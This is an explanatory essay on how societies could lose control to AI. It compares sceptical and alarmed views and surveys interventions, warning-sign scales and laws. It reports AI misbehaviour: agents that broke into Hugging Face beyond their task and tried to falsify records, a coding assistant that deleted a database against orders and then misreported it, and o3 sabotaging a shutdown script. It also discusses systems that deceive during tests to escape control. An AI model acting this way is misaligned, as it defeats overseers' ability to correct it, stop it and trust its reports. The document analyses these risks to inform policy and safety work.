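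On this definition, people could leave nearly everything to AI and remain in control, as long as they could still change their minds and get a different result. A population that received whatever its AI systems judged best for it would have lost control, even if it lived comfortably and the decisions were good. The definition also covers much smaller losses. Chin and colleagues accept that AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose some control, and that this has long been possible. An Australian who received a false debt notice lost some control over his finances and later got it back. Whether a loss is catastrophic depends on how much control people lose and whether they can recover it.

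Companies and governments may not find out that they can't take decisions back from AI until they try. In Christiano's story, the generals learn that they have lost control of the army only when it ignores an order. A government could check earlier by occasionally overruling its AI systems on something important and seeing whether its institutions could carry out the new decision. This would reveal missing staff and forgotten skills, but not an AI system that was seeking influence, because such a system would have good reason to obey until it could disobey successfully.

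## The view that societies can decline to hand over control

Writers who fear a gradual loss of control expect people to hand decisions to AI because doing so benefits them. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to be more careful. They think organisations test machines before relying on them, keep people in charge of important decisions, and withdraw machines that misbehave. If they are right and an AI can get power only from people who grant it, ordinary prudence could prevent a takeover even though nobody knows how to make an AI system's goals reliably match its makers' intentions.

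### Clever designers and foolish owners

Pinker made the argument in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), from which he adapted the Popular Science article *We're told to fear robots*. He mainly argues against the scenario in which someone gives an AI a harmless goal and the AI pursues it too literally. For example, an AI might flood a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam, or turn everything, including people, into paper clips because it was told to make them.

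Pinker thinks stories of AI takeover refute themselves because they require people brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine, yet foolish enough to "give it control of the universe without testing how it works". They also require a machine that can rewire brains but cannot work out what a simple instruction means. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes him as saying that no technologically sophisticated society would "invent and empower" a system that pursued one goal and ignored all others. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, Pinker (2019) complains that people who spread fear of AI imagine a technology without obvious safeguards and then announce that it needs them.

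His point about foolish owners works well against a single reckless handover, but less well against a series of small ones, like OpenBrain's in *AI 2027*. Testing also helps only if a system behaves during the test as it will later. A dam controller that misread its goal would probably flood the valley in a simulation first, but a system that understood its operators and had other aims could behave well in the simulation and differently afterward.

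The point about stupid machines has a similar gap, because a machine can understand what people want without acting on it. A swindler understands his victim's wishes well, and many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were exceeding their task.

Pinker also argues against the idea of a scheming AI. He says intelligence is the ability to reach goals and does not come with any particular goal. In his view, people want to dominate because they evolved in competition with one another, and a designed system need not want to. That is true, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about what a system with almost any goal would have reason to do, and does not rely on an instinct to dominate.

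He comes closest to saying that power must be given when he writes that, without human cooperation, even a power-hungry AI would remain an "impotent brain in a vat". He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that designs a better chip for itself but must wait for people to build a factory, supply it with energy and ship in materials from around the world. This is a good argument against a takeover within minutes, but cooperation includes much more than delegation. For example, a factory that fills a stranger's order is cooperating without handing over any decision.

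### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more detailed case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They consider AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, so they expect it to transform the economy, though over decades. They also accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that capability automatically becomes power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment.

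Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that human power comes from tools and knowledge more than from biology, since people today can alter the planet's climate and their distant ancestors, who had much the same brains, could not. They therefore compare AI with people using AI, and expect AI to have a decisive advantage in relatively few real tasks. Where superhuman speed is essential, as in a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools and people keep control of the whole. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Experiments in which an AI persuades people to give to charity are a poor test of the persuasion claim, since people often give anyway.

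Narayanan and Kapoor break the feared loss of control into two steps. First, greater capability gives AI systems more power, and then sufficiently powerful systems escape human control. Researchers who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to ensure that powerful systems will have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from becoming powerful. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, the law on who may prescribe drugs would still prevent a much more capable medical AI from signing a prescription, although the AI might get better at persuading a doctor to sign one.

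### Why careful institutions move slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and the much slower process of changing how organisations work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they could not safely learn by trial and error.

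The pair had earlier compiled a list of about 50 kinds of software that make predictions about individuals, such as who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used simple, decades-old statistical techniques. The pair attribute much of the delay in adopting newer methods to safety, because people find it hard to anticipate how a complicated model will fail. Their example is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learnt partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually meant that the doctor had noticed the problem.

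The sepsis tool shows why hospitals should be cautious, but it is weak evidence that they are, because many had installed it before outside researchers discovered how poorly it worked.

### Control without approving every action

Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve everything an AI does. They think this would waste most of the benefit of automation, and that either the person would end up approving decisions without checking them or the firm would lose to a less careful competitor. MIRI's example of two trading firms suggests something similar. But the MIRI essay treats human review and blind trust as the main alternatives, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor see a wide range of methods between the two.

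An organisation can audit a system before using it and periodically afterwards, monitor it, and call in a person only when something unusual happens. Engineers can limit what the system can reach, make its actions reversible, and add a circuit breaker that stops it automatically when a measurement passes a fixed limit. A simpler and more reliable AI can monitor a more capable one. At the imaginary power company, the dispatcher might let an AI adjust the power stations all day, while a separate fixed program rejected any order that would overload a line. He would have delegated many decisions, but the AI could not use them to black out the region unless it could also defeat the fixed program.

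Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of supervision and of specifying what the machines should do. They concede that firms will always be tempted to combine separate tasks and let AI run the whole process, which makes it harder to follow, but they think the resulting errors will discourage firms from going too far.

### What happens to reckless firms

Their main example of that discouragement is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious and relatively open, leads the industry. Cruise moved faster, had a worse safety record and lost its licence to operate in California. Its owner then decided to close the robotaxi business. Uber had a lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla has also been aggressive, and it faces lawsuits and investigations. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that poor safety caused much of the commercial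 failure, though four companies are too few to prove it.

They do not claim that markets are enough. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all competed by neglecting safety until governments made them bear the costs. Social media is their example of continuing failure, because regulators have been slow and it is hard to show that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Blame is easier to assign when a robotaxi hits someone, because the company responsible is obvious.

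The self-driving example therefore depends on accidents that are visible and small enough to survive. Cruise lost its licence after one of its cars dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. Regulators could punish the company, and other companies could learn from the accident. Such responses would not help if the first serious failure were catastrophic, or if the harm came as slowly as Kulveit and colleagues expect. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a company could be so large that its failure brought down civilisation before the market could punish it, which is one reason they oppose concentrating AI in a few hands. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, so their essay gives no reason to expect restraint from armies.

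### Where the argument needs delegation to be necessary

In its discussion of misaligned AI, the essay says that "long before a system would be granted access to consequential decisions", it would have to prove itself on less important ones. If someone asks a robot to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible and it steals them, its owner will switch it off and redesign it, and it will never get to run a factory. The reasoning goes like this:

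1. A misaligned AI can cause a catastrophe only if it has power over something important.
2. It gets that power when an institution grants it.
3. Institutions grant it only after the system has done well with less at stake.
4. A dangerously misaligned system would fail along the way.

The second step is the claim that delegation is necessary. If a system can take power without being given it, it can skip the trials, and the caution in the third step protects nobody. A different objection to the fourth step is that a deceptive system might behave well until it was promoted. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AIs to look for signs of dishonesty.

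The argument does not rest entirely on the second step, though. The essay briefly considers an agent that escapes and copies itself, and it recommends the same defences as for human criminals, including better cybersecurity and tougher infrastructure. Those defences would still matter if nobody had delegated anything. The essay therefore makes two separate claims. The first is that careful institutions will not empower a dangerous AI, which prevents a loss of control only if an AI cannot gain control without delegation. The second is a security claim, that defences will be strong enough to stop an AI that tries to take power for itself.

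### What adoption figures measure

If institutions are as careful as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, they should be handing decisions to AI slowly. The most regular figures on AI use come from the US Census Bureau, which asks businesses whether they have used AI in any of their functions during the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures published in August 2026. But the survey counts a bakery that asks a chatbot to write an advertisement the same as a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a mortgage.

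Large companies are adopting AI agents faster. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents beyond trials, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. The figures don't show whether the agents are doing routine tasks, such as answering customers' emails, or making major decisions, such as which factories to close.

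*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 Anthropic study of how people use its agents, comes closer to measuring delegation. New users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from checking every action to watching for trouble, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The agent's very longest runs nearly doubled in length over three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

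The same study looked at agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the agents' actions, and only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. Nearly half of the activity was software engineering. These results are reassuring about typical use, but they come from one company's customers, and Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions. Averages are also a poor guide to rare cases, and one irreversible action in a hospital or a bank may matter more than a million edits to a website.

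None of these sources measures authority over consequential decisions. Doing so would require finding out which important decisions an organisation makes with AI, how often its staff overrule the AI, and whether they could still do the job without it. Even the overrule rate would be ambiguous, because a loan officer who accepts 99% of an AI's recommendations may have checked them all and agreed, or may have stopped reading them.

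Surveys of doctors' use of AI can be read very differently. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander, a doctor who co-wrote *AI 2027*, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such surveys often count tasks like transcribing dictated notes. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. They add that a second opinion from an unreliable source can still catch a mistake. A doctor who asks for a second opinion usually still makes the decision.

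### The reply from AI 2027

Alexander's main objection is that the most cautious institutions will not determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals and courts may wait for decades, but the scenario in *AI 2027* depends mostly on adoption by AI companies, politicians and their staff, and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use the technology, and want to automate their own research. He cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week, and $800 million in contracts between the Pentagon and four AI companies. He also notes that in July 2025 the social network X briefly withdrew its chatbot Grok, which had started calling itself "MechaHitler", and then restored it for millions of users.

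These examples are better evidence of haste than of delegation. An official who uses a chatbot several times a week may be asking it to shorten memos, and Grok could embarrass its owner but did not run anything important. Alexander's argument about AI companies is much stronger, because a company can use AI in its own research without waiting to rebuild factories or get patients' consent. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, a company that uses its newest model for research has already adopted it, and its field lacks the long-established safety regulators that aviation and medicine have.

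Alexander also doubts that control can work without alignment once AI greatly surpasses people. He borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who said that a good password is enough to protect you from everyone except Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, against which nothing will help. Alexander thinks people facing a hostile superintelligence would be in the same position as people facing Mossad, and should try to avoid making such an enemy. He considers control valuable against weaker systems, and imperfect control buys time in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*.

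Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Alexander about how to treat a risk that may not exist. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that its true probability may be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 before better measurements removed most of the worry. Alexander replies that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as an ordinary risk. He recalls that in early 2020 many people dismissed a global pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions. His example shows that uncertainty is no reason to relax, but it doesn't establish how much a government should spend on a danger whose probability nobody can estimate.

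Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point because they felt he had largely talked past them. He treats self-improving AI as the central issue. They think self-improvement would leave the external obstacles in place, since a better-designed model would still have to gain experience of the world and be adopted by organisations. They say control without alignment is achievable and not even particularly hard. But they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

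They also say that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they predict slow effects even when capabilities advance quickly. This is consistent, but it means that laboratory progress can hardly count against the view. Evidence against it would have to come from outside the laboratory, for example if institutions began giving AI high-stakes work without trials, or if AI systems gained real power that nobody had granted.

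### What both camps signed

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In it, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), who include Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors, list 11 points of agreement. The statement grew out of a workshop where some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

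Both camps agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they define as systems that can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. They also agree that the world would not be normal at all if companies developed and deployed such systems within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect this, because they think building strong AGI would require long experience in the real world. The three authors from the other camp gave median dates between 2030 and 2035.

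The statement is surprisingly firm on delegation. It says everyone should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and avoid giving it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. It also says current systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including data centres, technology companies, nuclear weapons and government decisions. The statement therefore covers the private handover inside an AI company that is the main fear in *AI 2027*. In a footnote, *AI 2027* says it might make sense to hand over important decisions later, once somebody has rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or under adequate control.

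The signatories agree about what people should do, but they do not claim in the statement that people will do it or that doing it would be enough. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect methods of control to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to keep working.

### Whether power can be gained without being given

The July attack is a problem for the part of the sceptical argument that relies on careful institutions. Controlling some servers is far short of having power over a society, but OpenAI's agents gained that control without going through the promotion process that is supposed to keep dangerous systems away from anything important.

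Kapoor and Narayanan made a concession about misuse two months before the attack, when they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. Thompson accepts their account of AI's slow effects on jobs but is far more worried than they are about its dangers. They explained that their optimism about misuse had never depended on slow adoption, since an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to change. Their optimism depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on how well society prepares.

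They were writing about people who misuse AI, but the same reasoning applies to an AI that breaks into systems on its own. Slow adoption may leave fewer AI-controlled machines for an intruder to seize, but it does nothing to keep the intruder out of those that exist. If so, the disagreement about whether power can be taken is about security. The sceptics can point out that defenders own the networks and can search them for flaws first. Their opponents can answer that defenders must fix the flaws on many networks, while an intruder may need only one. Alexander's Mossad comparison assumes an attacker so capable that neither point matters much. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such an attacker will exist, at least while people have AI of their own.

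### Whether restraint survives competition

Both sides accept that requiring human approval for everything puts a firm at a competitive disadvantage. The sceptics think firms can give up such review and still keep control, and that regulators can stop competitors from abandoning less burdensome safeguards too. The record they cite supports them where harm is sudden, easy to trace and local. An airline that neglects safety can kill its own passengers, so its country has strong reason to regulate it. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but had no comparable race to neglect safety at nuclear power stations, because an accident hurts the country that allows it.

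That comparison also shows the limits of their case. AI in weapons resembles the arms race, and they exclude it. Research automation inside AI companies resembles it too if governments believe that whoever falls behind will lose a conflict, as governments do in *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor replied to this worry in 2025 that the United States and China were mostly competing to develop models, and that neither was rushing to adopt AI carelessly. But developing a model and adopting one are hardly separate for a company that is automating its own research.

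Declining to hand over control will keep societies safe only if the sceptics are right both that AI systems cannot take power they are not given and that institutions will keep withholding it despite competition. If AI systems can take power anyway, even cautious institutions are exposed to any that get past their defences. If competition wears restraint down, somebody will eventually hand power over. Opponents need to refute only one of the two claims to show that the protection could fail, but showing that it probably will fail is much harder.

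## Where each view would intervene

How much a society gains by refusing to delegate decisions to AI depends on how likely a catastrophe would be even if it refused. The dispute over whether AI can take power that nobody gave it therefore affects where to spend money and political effort. A government that thinks AI can gain control only if people hand decisions over to it would keep AI out of certain jobs. One that thinks a capable system could take power without being given it would worry more about which systems companies train and where they run them.

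### What refusing would be worth

Suppose there is an 80% chance that institutions hand important decisions to AI, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if they do and 4% if they don't. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The total risk is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.088, or 8.8%. If every institution refused to delegate, the risk would fall to 4%, a cut of about 55%.

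The result changes a great deal with the chance of catastrophe without delegation. The table keeps the other two invented numbers the same:

| Chance of catastrophe without delegation | Total risk | Risk if everyone refuses | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (delegation is necessary) | 8.0% | 0% | 100% |
| 4% | 8.8% | 4% | About 55% |
| 9% | 9.8% | 9% | About 8% |

People who agree that delegation is dangerous can therefore disagree completely about whether a ban on it is worth the trouble.

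The calculation assumes that refusing changes only whether institutions delegate, not either chance of catastrophe. But countries that are keen to delegate may also have careless AI companies, so forcing them to refuse might still leave their risk above 4%. Refusal might also lower the risk further, because AI companies with fewer customers would have less money to train more capable systems.

The benefit of some measures does not depend on the disputed number. If better computer security halved the chance of catastrophe both with and without delegation, it would halve the total risk in every row of the table. But halving both chances might be far harder than keeping AI out of a few ministries.

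### Seven interventions

| Intervention | View it follows from | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Halting or limiting training | A capable enough system can take power from almost any starting point | Systems that already exist; secret projects |
| Oversight of internal deployment | The decisive handover happens inside AI companies | Handovers elsewhere; companies beyond the regulator's reach |
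| Least privilege for agents | Access matters more than formal authority | Unknown security flaws; staff whom an AI persuades |
| Bans on delegating particular decisions | Catastrophe requires delegation | People who approve whatever AI advises; systems that break in |
| Tested human fallback | Delegation becomes dangerous when people cannot reverse it | Irreversible harm; systems that resist removal |
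| Preserving human influence in institutions | The handover is itself the catastrophe | A sudden takeover |
| Warning signs and emergency plans | Control could be lost in several ways, with some notice | A system that hides its aims; a first failure that is already catastrophic |

The interventions are compatible, and most people who worry about loss of control want several of them.

### Limiting the job, the access and the permissions

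The most detailed plan for restricting what people give to AI systems is the *Loss of Control Playbook*, which Stix and colleagues published in November 2025. They first searched 130 academic papers, think-tank reports and government publications, and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 described the outcome precisely enough to estimate its economic cost.

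The 12 scenarios include *AI 2027* and the blackout and lockout scenarios by Kalra and Boudreaux. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. That share may overstate how much of the literature is about extinction, because the harm from killing everyone is easier to estimate than the harm from a partial disaster.

Stix and colleagues use these costs to distinguish three degrees of failure. A "deviation" is easy to contain and costs less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from a US government list of national emergencies. "Bounded" loss of control, which describes eight of the 12 scenarios, does great damage, but people can eventually contain it. "Strict" loss of control is permanent.

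By this measure, the 2026 incidents were deviations. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that none of the incidents the leading companies have disclosed caused more than $1 billion of damage. But small failures can be early signs of large ones, as Stix and colleagues warn.

Researchers disagree about which abilities, and how much of each, an AI system would need to cause a loss of control. The playbook avoids this problem by focusing on choices that the people deploying a system already make about its job and setting, its access, and its permissions. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army can do much less harm than one that selects the army's targets. Stix and colleagues regard critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research as high-stakes settings. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of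 nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

For each kind of access, they recommend asking whether the task needs it, and then working out everything the system could do with it. For example, a system that can open cloud accounts can get more computers. OpenAI's agents needed software packages for the test in July, but probably did not need to get them through a service with a live internet connection. An engineer who had worked through the possible uses of that connection might have loaded the packages in advance.

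These checks are less useful for an AI adviser like the dispatcher's, which only makes recommendations, because a list of permissions cannot show whether anybody still reviews those recommendations. Stix and colleagues do, however, tell deployers to consider what they lose when people supervise less.

### When the limits give way

Stix and colleagues do not expect the limits they propose to work forever. A system with little access is less useful, so companies and governments will feel growing pressure to relax the limits as AI improves. More capable systems might also persuade people to relax them, or get around them in ways nobody has foreseen.

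Society would then enter the "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get for itself, everything it needs to cause a loss of control. People could bring this about by giving a capable system an important job and wide access. An AI could also bring it about by breaking through the restrictions on it, so the playbook doesn't treat delegation as necessary. In either case, it's possible that nothing has gone wrong yet and the system is doing excellent work.

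Disaster would still require a trigger, which could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Stix and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee that such a trigger will never occur, and conclude that a society in this state would probably lose control sooner or later. The conclusion is too strong. A constant 1% chance each year adds up to about 63% over a century, but if the chance started at 1% and improving safeguards halved it every year, the total would stay below 2%, however long the society remained vulnerable.

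An ordinary malfunction also seems a much weaker trigger than misalignment. The playbook's example is a rare string of characters that made older language models give absurd answers. A system that breaks down like this does not hide the fault or resist correction. Its owner can switch it off, unless it has already done irreparable damage or the owner can no longer manage without it.

The playbook's main advice is to stay out of the state of vulnerability, although Stix and colleagues think economic and strategic pressures make this implausible. If society enters it anyway, they want several layers of defence, including tests based on specific threats, close monitoring and emergency plans. These defences would have to hold for as long as the state lasted. Stix and colleagues leave the gradual loss of human influence out of the playbook because they consider it too uncertain.

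### Not building the system

People who think a superintelligent AI could escape from almost any confinement doubt that limits on access would be enough, and would rather nobody built one. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company did so. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

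Yudkowsky and Soares go further and want an international treaty that would ban anyone from running more than about eight of 2024's most advanced AI chips without monitoring. A rule about chips is easier to enforce than a rule about software, because few factories can make the chips and a large data centre is hard to hide when it uses as much electricity as a town. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train a system of a given ability, so the limit would have to keep falling, and inspectors might eventually have to look for sets of chips that fit in a single room.

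A halt also has to bind rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues, who do not propose a general halt, suggest that states could deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project racing towards superintelligence. This would work only if spies could find the project, and sabotage could start a war if the other side regarded it as an attack.

A halt would not affect existing systems, and people could keep putting those in charge of more and more. Narayanan and Kapoor might add that it would sacrifice large benefits to avoid a danger that ordinary defences can handle. But if Bostrom is right about how capable a superintelligence would be, halting is the only intervention in the table that does not require people to outwit one.

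### Inspecting what companies use themselves

*AI 2027* suggests a narrower target, a company's internal use of AI. Its most important handover involves models that OpenBrain uses only internally, so a regulator who examined only released products would miss it. An inspector with access to the company could ask which models do its research, which secure its network, and how much of the next model's design people still understand. An inspector at OpenAI might have asked why agents supposed to be isolated had crashed a shared service on 4 July.

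Inspections would help only if inspectors could understand what they saw. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits of leading AI developers, as saying that models become harder to oversee as they become more powerful. The company's records may also be too long for people to read, and an inspector who used AI to summarise them would need a reason to trust the summary. Inspectors from one country would also have no right to enter a laboratory in another.

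### Being able to take decisions back

In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system control part of a chemical plant for 35 days. The plant kept its separate safety equipment, which could stop the process if pressure or temperature became dangerous. The staff could surely have gone back to running the process themselves after 35 days, but after ten years of AI control, many of them might never have run it.

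A company can test whether it could manage without its AI by switching it off on purpose. A regulator might require a hospital, for instance, to show every year that it could treat patients safely for 72 hours without AI. The hospital would have to decide in advance which faults should make staff stop relying on the system, and who could give that order at night. After switching the AI back on, the hospital could limit it to giving advice for a few weeks while doctors compared its proposals with their own decisions.

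Fallback of this kind protects mainly against the passive loss of control, because a scheming system could behave perfectly in the drill and then resist a real shutdown. Keeping people trained for work that a machine normally does is also expensive, and a company that did so alone would lose business to rivals that didn't. Regulators would therefore have to require it of every company, much as they require airline pilots to train in flying by hand.

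People could keep these skills and still have little say in what AI-run institutions do. Kulveit and colleagues have therefore proposed ways to preserve human influence, such as measuring how much of it remains, restricting what AI systems may own, and giving people AI representatives to argue for their interests. An AI could easily evade the ownership restriction by using a human front man, as Karnofsky's escaped systems do. An AI representative might help someone who could not follow a complicated negotiation, but that person would be handing over another decision to keep influence over the rest. None of these measures would stop a system that could overthrow the institutions they protect.

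### Watching for signs

A government unsure which view is right might prefer to wait for evidence, if it knew what to look for. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that American intelligence analysts used during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. Analysts decide in advance what would signal danger, then record each time they see it.

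The three authors, who work at a think tank called the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), list seven such signs in AI systems: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without authorisation, competently pursuing a wrongly learnt goal, and drifting away from intended behaviour over time. They combine these into a scale of warning levels:

| Level | What people have observed |
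|---|---|
| 0 | No signs |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several research findings of the same sign |
| 3 | Similar incidents across different products or uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, several signs together, concealment or measurable harm |
| 5 | Harm on a large scale that people can no longer correct |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give several examples of signs in ordinary use, including a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025 after being told repeatedly to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the originals. The researchers interpret this as an attempt to avoid correction. That is possible, but language models also invent plausible data when there is nothing to hide.

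In 79 of 100 runs of an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script that would have shut down its environment. Clearer instructions to allow the shutdown made some models sabotage the script less often, but did not stop them all.

The July attack on Hugging Face, five months after the report appeared, does not fit the scale neatly. The agents took resources without authorisation, some tried to falsify records, and a real company was harmed, which suggests Level 4. But the agents were taking part in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, and the scale does not account for tests that have effects outside the test environment.

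Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level the world has reached and acknowledge that warnings may come too late. Control might fail in a way nobody thought to watch for. By Level 4, the systems may already be in use everywhere and act faster than people can respond.

The report distinguishes losing control *to* AI from losing control *of* AI, which are roughly the passive and active kinds of loss. But all seven signs describe the behaviour of AI systems. If a ministry's officials stopped reading what they signed, but its AI were honest and reliable, none of the signs would appear. Somebody would have to monitor the officials as well to notice that kind of loss.

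A warning also achieves little unless somebody has the authority and a plan to act on it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leave countermeasures to later papers. Stix and colleagues ask for emergency plans that governments could easily put into effect. These plans would have to settle who may order a data centre to shut down and how hospitals that depend on it would cope.

### What the law requires

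By December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States had halted or capped the training of AI models. The EU's AI Act does require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, includes loss of control among these risks.

The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Stix and colleagues point out that this definition, taken literally, would cover an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. They doubt the drafters meant to include such cases. The code gives developers considerable freedom to choose their own safeguards.

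The AI Act's duty of human oversight also covers high-risk systems outside infrastructure, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Organisations that use such systems must assign someone with suitable training and authority to oversee them. The duty had not taken effect by December 2026. It requires supervision but doesn't require organisations to prove they could manage without the AI. The Act also exempts military systems.

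An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, has since 2018 restricted decisions made entirely by machines when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company might try to avoid this by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. In 2023 the EU's highest court made that harder by ruling that a credit agency's score can count as the decision if a lender relies on it heavily. But the law protects individuals and would not stop a government from letting AI plan its budget.

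California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes furthest on internal deployment. Large AI developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments of internal use. These are duties to disclose, so a company may still let AI run its research if it explains how it manages the danger.

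SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which include loss of control, as Stix and colleagues note. But the version California enacted counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably not have qualified on that ground.

The United States has no comparable federal law. In September the heads of several leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal and external safety audits, but AP reports that it is voluntary. Congress has not yet passed any of the stronger proposals before it.

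One of these is the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown in an emergency. Its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, says it is needed to prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The penalty for defying a slowdown or shutdown order would be up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

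Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but it might not have covered that attack. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill applies only to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Lieu's bill and the IST scale share the weakness of treating testing as separate from the outside world.

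Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that would make it harder for the government to stop a model. Baker Botts reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and could do so only if there was a foreseeable risk that the model would soon kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Requiring a judge protects companies against arbitrary orders. But a model might escape before the hearing, and if it had concealed its aims, the department would have little evidence to present.

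Other proposals are broader. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes Senate negotiators' plans to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and give the government power to block unsafe models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan interest in ideas ranging from kill switches to a ban on superintelligence, and mentions a newly elected congressman who wants to pause AI development. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump remains president and dislikes anything that might slow the industry. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may act before Congress does.

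Congress could also override some state AI laws, as both the Senate plan and Anthropic's draft propose. If a federal law replaced SB 53 and covered only released models, California would no longer receive regular reports on how AI companies use their most advanced systems internally.
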